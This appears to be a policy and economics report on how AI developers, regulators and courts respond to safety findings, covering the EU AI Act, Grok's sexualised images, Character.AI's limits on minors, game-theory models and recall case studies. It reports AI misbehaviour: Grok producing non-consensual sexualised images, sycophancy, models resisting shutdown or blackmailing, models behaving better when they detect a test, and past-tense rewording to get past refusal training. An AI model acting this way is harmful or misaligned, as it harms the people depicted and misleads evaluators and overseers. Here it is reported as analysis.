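The EU AI Act gives a regulator the most power over the product. The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, order the model withdrawn or recalled, and fine a developer that refuses. It may first open talks in which the developer can offer its own remedy. Only developers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August, so it is hard to say how readily it will do so.

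The Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person can sue by proving a defect and does not have to prove carelessness. A company can be liable if it fails to supply an update needed to keep the product safe. If it refuses a court order to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective, so firms gain less from keeping test results secret. However, the directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it gives little help to someone a chatbot has merely insulted or misled.

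California's law applies to the largest developers and defines critical incidents narrowly. The definition covers, for instance, deaths or injuries that result when a developer loses control of a model. An evaluation showing that a model could help someone attack a power grid would not normally count, and the law doesn't require the developer to withdraw the model.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and protect children. A year later, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was also investigating AI developers across the industry, including OpenAI and Anthropic. An inquiry carries no fine, but it forces a company to produce documents, which may make a later penalty more likely.

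The White House accord has much less force because no court can enforce it. President Trump, who signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, called it "morally binding". It could still have some effect, because an outside auditor may find problems that a company would have missed or kept quiet. It also resembles the voluntary clean-up in Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model, in which firms do just enough that campaigning for a stricter law is not worth the effort.

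### Grok's sexualised images

Users of X began asking Grok in late December 2025 to undress people in photographs. Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics studied images Grok made between December 25 and January 1. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that 53% contained people in "minimal attire", 81% of whom appeared to be women, and 2% appeared to be 18 or younger. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok produced at least 23,000 sexualised images of children.

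Between January 2 and 5, French ministers reported X to prosecutors. During those days, Grok's account also acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes (ARY News, *Grok image generation only available for THESE users*, 2026). On January 5, the British regulator Ofcom contacted X and gave it until January 9 to explain itself.

The first restriction came on January 9, when Grok announced that only paying subscribers could create or edit images on X. Republic World's *Elon Musk's X Limits Grok Image Generation to Paid Users After Backlash* reports that when a Reuters reporter asked Grok to put him in a bikini, it refused and said he needed a subscription. But the separate Grok app still made images for anyone. Thubron's *Grok image generation is now paywalled on X amid AI "undressing" controversy* reported the same day that non-subscribers could still edit images on X itself,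 except by asking in a public reply. A British government spokesperson said the change proved that "X can move swiftly when it wants to do so".

The restriction may have reduced the number of sexualised images Grok produced without stopping them. One count before the restriction found about 6,700 an hour. Afterwards the analyst Genevieve Oh counted more than 1,500 an hour, according to Geo News' *Grok's image generation now available to paid users only* (2026). If both counts used the same method, output fell by about three-quarters. Geo News also reports that in-app purchases on X had risen 18% by that Thursday. It attributes the rise to the restriction, but X introduced the restriction late that day, so most of the rise must have come earlier.

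By January 11 Malaysia and Indonesia had suspended access to Grok (Indonesia Tribune, *It's a Scam*, 2026). The next day Ofcom opened a formal investigation. It can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to block a site (Mann, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, 2026). By January 15 X had announced a second restriction. It said it had stopped Grok from posting sexualised images publicly and had added further limits in countries where such images are illegal.

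Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok with clothed photographs of themselves and one another, often telling it that the person had not agreed or would be humiliated. NDTV's *Grok Creates Sexualised Images Even When Told Subjects Don't Consent* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between January 14 and 16, and with 29 of 43 on January 27 and 28. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests every time.

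Grok's rate fell from 82% to 67%, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if nothing had changed. Reuters could not tell whether xAI had altered anything, and xAI answered its questions with "Legacy Media Lies". The change was clearer in public, where Grok's account had stopped producing the flood of images.

Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks after X announced the second restriction. A government that lifts a block because of an announcement gives up its strongest form of pressure before anyone has checked whether the fix works. Ofcom called the new measures "a welcome development" but continued its investigation. The European Commission was more cautious and opened its own on January 26.

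In June, the magazine WIRED found dozens of sexualised fakes of famous women still on Grok's website, and some disappeared after it asked about them. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reports that users were getting past the filters with veiled descriptions. It adds that Canada's privacy commissioner had provisionally concluded that xAI may have broken the law by not building in safeguards from the start, and had seen no evidence yet that the new ones worked. PCWPlus' *Bármit is mond Elon Musk, az X-re átnevezett Twitteren még mindig vannak* reports that by September, checks by the New York Times and a Canadian child protection centre suggested that Grok was under tighter control, but that abusive images of children were still on X.

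xAI also turned on its users. In July it sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, as Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reports. This was consistent with Musk's position since January that the person who requests an illegal image is to blame for it. Suing users may deter some of them, but it leaves the product as it was.

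Some customers, by contrast, wanted fewer restrictions. For *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'*, Novak (2026) obtained complaints about Grok sent to the FTC. One complainant wanted no restrictions, and another described a "mass cancellation" of subscriptions. These are unverified statements from a few angry people, but they show that xAI risked losing some customers if it tightened the filters.

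Official penalties have been slow. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) was still open in mid-October. Ofcom had found that accounts that had not passed an age check could access some pornography on X, and X fixed this as soon as it was told. Ofcom then set aside that part of the case for the time being to concentrate on illegal content. The Commission's investigation was also unresolved in early December. X had been fined €120 million under the EU's Digital Services Act in December 2025, before the Grok case.

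SpaceX, which now includes xAI, told investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal claims, including some about Grok.

Gaps in the law may have affected what X chose to restrict. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom decided it could not investigate the standalone Grok tool for creating illegal images because the law mainly covers services where users share content with one another. X's restrictions were strictest on its public feed, but this may be a coincidence, since most of the criticism also came from there.

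Vergnolle argues that Europe already had the rules it needed. The Digital Services Act requires X to assess the risks of its service, but none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item". A new EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect on December 2. The ban makes these tools clearly illegal, but it raises the expected penalty only if it is enforced.

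### Character.AI's limits on minors

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, and many of its users have been teenagers. Most of the pressure on the company came from bereaved parents and their lawyers.

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October. At about the same time, Character.AI announced new safeguards, including a pop-up directing people who mentioned suicide to a helpline, changes to the model for minors and a reminder that the chatbot was not a person.

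In December 2024 two Texas families sued Character.AI, alleging that one of its chatbots had suggested to a 17-year-old that killing his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time. Within days, the company described a separate model for teenagers and promised parental controls, and the Texas attorney general opened an investigation.

Character.AI also contested Garcia's lawsuit, arguing that the US constitution protected the chatbot's words as free speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept this argument at an early stage and allowed most of the case to proceed, including claims that the product was defective. The ruling did not find the company liable, but it rejected for now a defence that might have ended this and similar cases quickly.

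More families sued in September 2025, the month of the FTC's order. On October 28 two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The next day Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by November 25 and limit them to two hours a day until then. In January 2026 the company and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle several of the families' lawsuits on undisclosed terms.

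The company's measures became stricter as the pressure grew, from pop-ups to a separate model to a partial withdrawal. The sequence doesn't show which pressure mattered most. The company had probably been preparing the ban for some time when the senators introduced their bill. It said that fewer than 10% of its users were minors, so it could afford a ban that it could not have afforded if most of its customers were children. Acting early may also have helped it argue against a stricter law, as Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett would predict.

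Character.AI and X made their first changes without waiting for a verdict. Both faced claims about identifiable victims, which juries, voters and journalists easily understand. A finding that a model is slightly more likely to mislead its users would probably put much less pressure on a developer.

### How a weak rule can reduce safety

Stronger pressure doesn't always produce a safer product, particularly if it falls on the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that creates a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals. The developer first decides how safe to make the model, and the specialist can then make it safer. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product, but each extra unit of safety costs more than the one before.

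Suppose they split the revenue equally, and each point of safety adds 1 to that revenue. Raising safety by some number of points costs a company the square of that number, divided by 100. These numbers come from one of the paper's examples, multiplied by 100.

| Rule | Developer's safety level | Final safety level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 25 | 50 | 18.75 | 18.75 |
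| Specialist must reach 40 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| Developer must reach 30 and specialist 60 | 30 | 60 | 21 | 21 |

Without a rule, the developer provides 25 points of safety and the specialist adds 25, for a total of 50. A rule requiring the final product to reach at least 40 can make it less safe, because the developer can then do no safety work and rely on the law to make the specialist supply all 40 points. The developer earns slightly less revenue but saves the whole cost of its safety work.

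Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on the specialist will backfire in this way whenever costs have this form and both companies share the revenue. The rule has to require less safety than the companies would have provided anyway, but not so little that the developer ignores it. In this example, any minimum between 37.5 and 50 reduces safety. In a simulation with three specialists, a rule that applied only to them made two of the three products less safe.

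A rule that binds both companies avoids the problem. In the last row of the table, each company does more safety work and earns more, because it can count on the other to do its share. Without the rule, they could promise each other to do this work, but the specialist would profit by breaking its promise once the developer had done its share. This may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

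These results depend on the strong assumptions that safety is a single number everyone can observe, customers pay more for it, nobody breaks the rules, and the specialist can make up for any safety work the developer leaves out. In practice, a hospital software company may be able to add a filter to a chatbot, but it can't remove dangerous knowledge from another company's model. If the company couldn't meet the minimum safety level alone, it would have to abandon the product or persuade the developer to do more, and the developer would then have a reason to keep investing in safety.

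The model also leaves out lawsuits, public criticism and harm to people who are not customers. It therefore supports regulating developers as well as the companies that adapt their AI models, as the EU AI Act does, but it is weaker evidence that any particular law has made AI less safe.

### Lawsuits and new medical devices

Companies often object that lawsuits discourage innovation. If so, liability could delay the safer products it is meant to encourage. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) tested this objection with data on 45 leading medical device companies between 1995 and 2020. It examined large groups of lawsuits that American federal courts handle together and how often each company applied to the FDA to sell a new device.

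While a company was defending such lawsuits, which lasted about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to apply for a new device of the same type in a given year. Other companies selling that type of device also slowed down, by about half as much. But the defendants did not slow down in other types of device, their patenting did not fall, and applications recovered soon after the lawsuits ended.

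Galasso and Luo suggest several reasons why a company might wait to replace a dangerous device when patients sue. Lawsuits take up money and managers' time, and the company may want to see what safety standard the court sets. Lawyers also advise caution about redesigning a product during a lawsuit, because in some states patients can use the new design as evidence that the old one was defective. The EU's new directive reduces this last problem, since a court may not treat a product as defective merely because a better version came out later.

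Companies that get sued may differ from others in ways that also slow their development of new products, so Galasso and Luo looked for outside causes of lawsuits. Between 1999 and 2019 the FDA kept 5.8 million reports of device problems in a database that the public could not see. Public reports made lawsuits more likely, but hidden ones did not. In 2008 the Supreme Court barred many lawsuits over devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review, and lawsuits over those devices fell. Using either the reports or the ruling, Galasso and Luo again found that litigation reduced new products.

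The hidden database is also direct evidence that publicity raises p, since patients had suffered whether or not their lawyers could read the reports.

The devices that companies did introduce during and after the lawsuits seem to have been safer. They had fewer reports of problems, and a smaller share of those reports involved injury or death. Companies also filed more safety-related patents while the lawsuits continued. But Galasso and Luo did not know how many patients used each device, so fewer reports could partly reflect fewer users. Doctors may also have stopped using such devices on their sickest patients.

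Liability may therefore both improve the next product and delay it. Seven years would be a very long delay in AI, since ChatGPT has existed for only four. But an AI developer can change its product without applying to a regulator, and Character.AI kept changing its product while the lawsuits against it continued.

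## Profit expectations and competition

In the payoff model, expected future profit affects a firm's choice between fixing a product and disputing the finding, but current profit doesn't. Expected future profit can favor either choice. If customers prefer the faulty version, the firm loses future sales (q) by fixing it, so it has a reason to dispute the finding. But if a scandal would drive customers away from everything the firm sells, the loss (L) includes all those future sales, so the firm has a reason to fix the fault.

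Suppose a fix costs a firm 15, saves it 5 in legal and publicity costs, and cuts the chance of a scandal by 8 percentage points. If a scandal would destroy a fifth of the firm's future profit, the fix pays only when future profit is above 625. A firm with a single product that will earn 100 in future profit would leave the fault alone, while a firm with ten such products would fix it.

AI developers are an extreme case, because most of their value comes from profits they have yet to earn. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, but its IPO price in November valued it at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares promised to employees and others, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A 1% fall from that price would cost shareholders about $15 billion. The EU AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of turnover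 would be about $140 million on Anthropic's 2025 revenue. Investors could punish a developer far more than a regulator could, but only if they thought a finding threatened its future profits.

### What recalls do to share prices

Economists measure investors' reactions with event studies, which compare the change in a firm's share price around an announcement with the change they would expect from the wider market's movement. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion announces a recall, and its shares fall 2% on a day when they would otherwise have risen 1%. The recall has cost shareholders about 3%, or $300 million. If the repairs cost $25 million, investors must expect another $275 million of damage, such as from lawsuits and lost customers.

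*The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985) examines drug and car recalls, including 63 car recalls between 1975 and 1981. Shareholders of the recalling firms lost far more than the recalls cost. Later economists quote the paper's estimate that these losses were twelve times the direct cost, the same ratio as in the invented example. Competitors' shares also fell.

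Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the result for cars, corrected what they saw as problems in the data and method, and found little evidence that recalls hurt the shareholders of either the recalling firm or its competitors. This is plausible because car recalls are routine, so investors will already have allowed for some.

Even if the larger estimate is right, the prospect of a loss gives firms a reason to hide dangerous cars as well as to make safer ones, because investors react to the announcement.

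In *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?* (2009), Yubo Chen, Shankar Ganesan and Yong Liu studied about 150 recalls of American consumer products between 1996 and 2007. They found that share prices fell more when firms acted early, before anyone had reported an injury, than when firms waited. They suggest that investors took an early recall as a sign that the problem was serious enough to leave the firm no choice.

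When a firm waits until people get hurt, some of the bad news may reach investors before the recall, so the share price may fall less on the day itself. Firms that act early may also have worse problems. A smaller fall therefore doesn't show that waiting is more profitable, but a manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's share price could still conclude that it is.

By contrast, Meike Eilert and colleagues found in *Does It Pay to Recall Your Product Early?* (2017) that investors punished carmakers for delaying recalls. The cars in their study were already under investigation, so investors knew about the possible defect and learned less from a recall. If that explains the difference, a firm loses less by recalling promptly when the possible defect is already public.

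A safety failure at one firm can also hurt its competitors. *Rising From the Ashes* (Cleeren, van Heerde and Dekimpe, 2012), a study of 60 full recalls of groceries and similar goods in Britain and the Netherlands, warns that shoppers may assume other products in the same category are also at fault. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic similarly told investors that a serious incident at any leading AI developer could damage its business, even if its own models had caused no harm.

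### Two developers with the same fault

Competition can stop a firm from fixing a fault that it would otherwise fix. For example, two AI developers might each make a profit of 100 from models that share a fault. Fixing it costs 5 and makes a model slightly less useful, so if only one developer does it, customers worth 30 in profit move to the other.

A developer that keeps the fault has a 10% chance of losing 200, an expected penalty of 20. If its rival has fixed the fault, the chance rises to 25% and the expected penalty to 50, because courts and critics can then see that the fault was avoidable. The table gives one developer's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

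| | Rival fixes the fault | Rival keeps the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the fault | 95 | 65 |
| Keep the fault | 80 | 80 |

Both developers do best if both fix the fault. But a developer that fixes it alone ends up with 65 instead of 80, so it will do so only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to fix it too. Two companies that would both prefer to sell the safer model may keep selling the less safe one because neither trusts the other to make the fix.

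Both developers would make the fix if an outside evaluator could confirm to each that the other was making it. One developer could also publicly make the fix first, since its rival would then earn more by following (95) than by not following (80). The first developer would lose customers only until its rival caught up, which might take weeks for a change to a filter.

The problem would be harder if one developer's fix did not change the other's chance of a penalty. A developer that kept the fault while its rival fixed it would then earn 110, so each would keep the fault whatever it expected the other to do. Each would also gain by breaking a promise to fix it, so they would need a rule with a penalty. Under either assumption, an extra expected fine of just over 15 makes fixing the fault the better choice regardless of what the rival does.

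Customers can also give a developer a reason to fix a fault even if its competitors don't. If being the only one to fix it cost the developer less than 15 in lost business, it would go ahead without waiting for the others. This is more likely when the fault annoys paying customers, as when an agent deletes their files, than when it endangers strangers.

### Promises that depend on rivals

The companies' policies describe something like this game. Anthropic's original 2023 safety policy committed it to pausing training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

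Anthropic's stated reason was that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to bind the company alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

The argument is reasonable if a pause by Anthropic would change nothing at other companies. But in the two-developer example, a firm promise is useful because it makes the rival more confident. A promise to pause only when comfortably ahead gives a rival much less to rely on, especially because Anthropic decides whether it is ahead. However, rivals may never have believed the old pledge, since it would have been very expensive to keep.

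OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that sets its safeguards against severe harm, has a clause for the same situation. If another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that type of danger. It must first confirm "rigorously" that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
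- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared in April 2025. That version of the framework still seems to have been in force on September 1, 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* linked to it. But The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI had announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, so the clause may change.

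The reasoning behind the clause is sound for some dangers. If a rival's chatbot will already help anyone build a weapon, an attacker will use that one, and a strict filter on ChatGPT prevents little. The reasoning is weaker for models that act on their own, because uncontrolled agents from two companies can do more damage than those from one.

The third condition prevents two companies from undercutting each other indefinitely, since they can't both be the more protective one, but several careful companies could still lower their safeguards to just above the level of a careless one. OpenAI also makes the first judgement itself. Its internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide.

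### Slowing down without waiting for rivals

Some developers have slowed down alone, so competition does not fully explain their behavior. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and twice paused training. It says the September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company's new safety requirements slow its releases. According to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work around August.

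InfoCom also reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks. Anthropic said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident, which suggests it wasn't responding to an embarrassing finding.

These slowdowns may have cost less than the companies imply. *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027* (Perez, 2026) reports Brockman's statement that OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) grew 70% in the third quarter, the same quarter as OpenAI's first pause. The growth figure is unaudited, and the cost of a pause would show up later, when the delayed model would have gone on sale. Still, a pause of a few weeks evidently did not cause customers to leave in large numbers.

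Customers seem to notice when a rival's model is better. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% in the same quarter, and in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz attributes the slower growth partly to a period when its models were weaker. Developers can therefore probably withstand short delays, but not a model that stays worse than its rivals' for long.

### The case for slowing together

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, Amodei wrote that if developers spent an extra year or two making models safer before they reach critical levels of capability, it could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination within the industry and between governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI and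 Elon Musk backed his call.

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's later filing with the US financial regulator as saying that it will host the evaluators whatever others do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. That fits the February policy, but it fits less well with what Amodei said on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes his promise to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment, without bending to "business or political pressure". An unconditional promise would be more useful to a nervous rival, but the company has now described its position as both conditional and unconditional.

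Altman has spoken about the lack of trust. When asked in November whether Anthropic's approach was safe, he said he didn't know, and that Anthropic didn't really know what OpenAI was doing either. He called this a "race dynamic in the fog of war".

OpenAI proposed a remedy soon afterwards. According to InfoCom, Altman and Brockman want shared standards that require developers to show their safeguards are adequate before their models pass each new level of capability. Companies that take more precautions would then not fall behind. OpenAI favours measuring capability with "perplexity", which indicates how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests.

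The proposal leaves open who would enforce it. Perplexity is also a poor basis for trust at present. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that it is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

Commercial interest may also explain these proposals. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports OpenAI's argument that international standards would solve "collective action problems", and links to another story headed "AI safety or market control?" A slowdown would give the leading companies longer to sell their existing models before a rival overtook them. Evaluators and safety reports also cost a small company about as much as a large one, so they burden newcomers more. DuPont had a similar interest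 in the worldwide limit on CFCs.

Both explanations may be true, and DuPont's interest did not make that limit a bad rule. It is better to judge a proposal by whether it binds the companies that make it and lets outsiders check compliance than by the companies' motives. By that standard, resident evaluators do fairly well, but a capability limit that each company measures with its own code does badly.

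Private agreements among competitors to hold back products may also break competition law, so firms have a legitimate reason to want governments involved.

### Flattery and returning users

Competition can also make the harmful version of a product the more profitable one. For example, Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (New York Times, November 2025) that a sycophantic update to GPT-4o had done well in trials because people who used it were more likely to return to ChatGPT. OpenAI released and then reversed the update in April 2025.

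OpenAI later made ChatGPT less flattering and better at responding to distress, as pressure to do so grew. In August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued the company. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September.

In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. He set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Such a target gives employees an incentive to make the chatbot more flattering if flattery increases use, even though it doesn't require them to.

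People also come back to a chatbot because it is helpful, so more use is not harmful in itself. In a four-week trial with 981 people, researchers from MIT and OpenAI found in 2025 that those who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. This is a correlation, and lonely people may use ChatGPT more.

How much a developer gains from longer conversations depends on how it charges. When subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, longer conversations cost the company money, though heavy users may be less likely to cancel. Advertising, which OpenAI began testing in ChatGPT in early 2026, makes the extra time more directly valuable.

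OpenAI's revenue is also shifting toward businesses, which Perez reports now provide most of it, up from around 30%. A company that buys an agent to process invoices has little use for flattery, so OpenAI should have less incentive to make its models flatter users. But that customer does want the invoices processed, which gives OpenAI a reason to make its agents persistent, and persistence was part of what went wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra.

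### What Anthropic told its shareholders

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after the company and some existing holders sold about 980 million of them for $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. For the offering, Anthropic had to publish its accounts and describe the risks to investors. Risks took up 93 of the 335 pages in the version of its filing made public in October, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The risks listed included models that resist shutdown or blackmail people, and "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

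The length is weak evidence of candour. Companies commonly list every risk they can think of before a share sale, partly because investors find it harder to sue over a risk the company disclosed.

*Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports on an earlier draft of the filing. In that draft, Anthropic said that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, although it believed the market would reward safe systems. It also said that new models lead customers to use its products more, which increases revenue, and that a steady stream of releases was "inherent" to staying at the frontier. The draft did not disclose how much the company spends on safety research, but Anthropic had said separately that in one sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety.

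Anthropic also warned in the draft that its models may recognise when they are being evaluated, which limits its ability to judge how safe they are. Anthropic will find it harder to answer an outside finding by citing its own good test results now that it has told investors this.

Anthropic's spending commitments give it a reason to keep releasing models. The Tech Portal puts them at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Anthropic must pay much of this even if it has few customers. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale, so it could survive a delay of some months. The greater danger is that customers leave during the delay and Anthropic still has to pay the later bills.

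Outside shareholders can't easily dictate the company's decisions, because the seven founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes and a separate trust chooses four of the seven directors. This protects the founders if they decide to delay a model, but they could also use the same control to release one that worried other shareholders.

### OpenAI's postponed listing

OpenAI has put off selling shares to the public. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that in September Altman ruled out a sale in 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment" because of the work needed on safety. Brockman has since said that OpenAI could be ready in 2027. A delay spares the company investors' quarterly expectations while it deals with its incidents, but it also avoids selling shares when those incidents would lower the price.

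OpenAI's revenue may be another reason. La Región's *La creadora de ChatGPT prevé salir a Bolsa en 2027* (2026) reports that documents sent to investors put annualised revenue at around $50 billion, about $20 billion below forecast. Axios had reported a conflicting figure of nearly $70 billion in September. Both figures are unaudited.

Revenue for a whole year can differ greatly from an annualised figure. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Those accounts came from a leak that the Financial Times verified, not an official filing. Anthropic's figures come from its filing, but quarterly results, including its third-quarter figure of $16.96 billion, are normally unaudited.

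Preparing for a share sale might also tempt a company to cut spending that brings in no revenue. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

A stock market listing makes it riskier for a company to hide a serious safety finding. If the share price falls when the truth comes out, shareholders can sue for their losses. They have to prove that the company misled them about something important, but not that the model injured anyone. When a fault's victims are hard to identify, a shareholder lawsuit may be the most likely way for the company to face a large penalty.

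## Whether the response removed the harm

After a firm changes a product, the obvious check is to repeat the original evaluation. A better score doesn't always mean that the product now hurts fewer people.

A fix may cover only the cases in the test. Suppose an evaluator asks a chatbot 100 dangerous questions and it answers 40 of them. The developer trains it to refuse those questions, and on a repeat of the test it answers 2. It might still answer 30 of 100 new questions on the same subjects. The repeated test would then show a 95% improvement, when the real one is 25%.

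For *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion reworded 100 harmful requests as questions about history, so that "how do I make this?" became "how did people make this?" GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests, but with 88% when they tried up to 20 rewordings of each, according to the AI model that judged the answers. They were also able to train a model to refuse past-tense requests, but other wordings remain untested.

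A fix can also move the harm somewhere the test doesn't cover, as when OxyContin users turned to heroin. A developer that tests only its own chatbot won't notice if the people it refuses get the same help from an open-weight model.

Finally, the product may behave differently during a test than in normal use. Volkswagen deliberately designed cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. AI models also sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave better as a result, although nobody intended them to.

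### Volkswagen's emissions software

In an official emissions test, a car sits on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the test from signals such as the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the pollution controls in full during a test but turned them down on the road to save fuel and make parts last longer. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

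The West Virginia University researchers found the excess emissions by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. A Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had passed laboratory tests.

In December 2014 Volkswagen recalled about 500,000 American cars for a software update that it said would solve the problem. California's air regulator re-tested the cars in May 2015 and found that emissions had fallen somewhat but were still much too high. The regulator's engineers also devised a laboratory test that repeated one part of the standard test pattern, and emissions climbed as the test went on. The regulators refused to approve the next year's models without an explanation, and in September Volkswagen admitted what it had done.

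The update made Volkswagen's cheating more effective. According to the facts the company accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017, its engineers suspected that some cars were switching into test mode on the road and that this was straining their exhaust systems. They used the recall to add a check on the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers, so that the software could distinguish tests from normal driving more reliably.

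Repeating the official test could not have shown that the cars still polluted too much after the recall, because they passed it both before and after. Steven Barrett and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the excess pollution from the affected cars in the United States had caused about 59 early deaths. Since 2017 the European Union has required new car models to pass a test on real roads as well as in the laboratory.

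### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to keep watching the road. NHTSA began investigating it in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles. The agency's closing summary, NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), covers 956 crashes. Investigators set aside about half, because they lacked data, for instance, or because another driver was at fault. They sorted the other 467 into three groups:

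- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least brake for.
- In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had turned off the automatic steering without meaning to.

Driver misuse of Autopilot apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes. NHTSA concluded that the system encouraged drivers to trust it more than they should and did too little to keep them attentive.

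On December 5, 2023, Tesla decided to recall 2,031,220 vehicles, and it filed its report with NHTSA a week later. In that report, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla accepted that its controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in some circumstances. It said it was acting to resolve the investigation, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". Tesla therefore reformulated the product while contesting the finding.

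The remedy was a software update that enlarged the warnings on two models and moved them higher on the screen. It also checked the driver's attention more strictly just after Autopilot came on and near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway. Drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings would lose Autopilot for a week. The update added a setting that slowed the car more noticeably when a driver cancelled the steering by accident.

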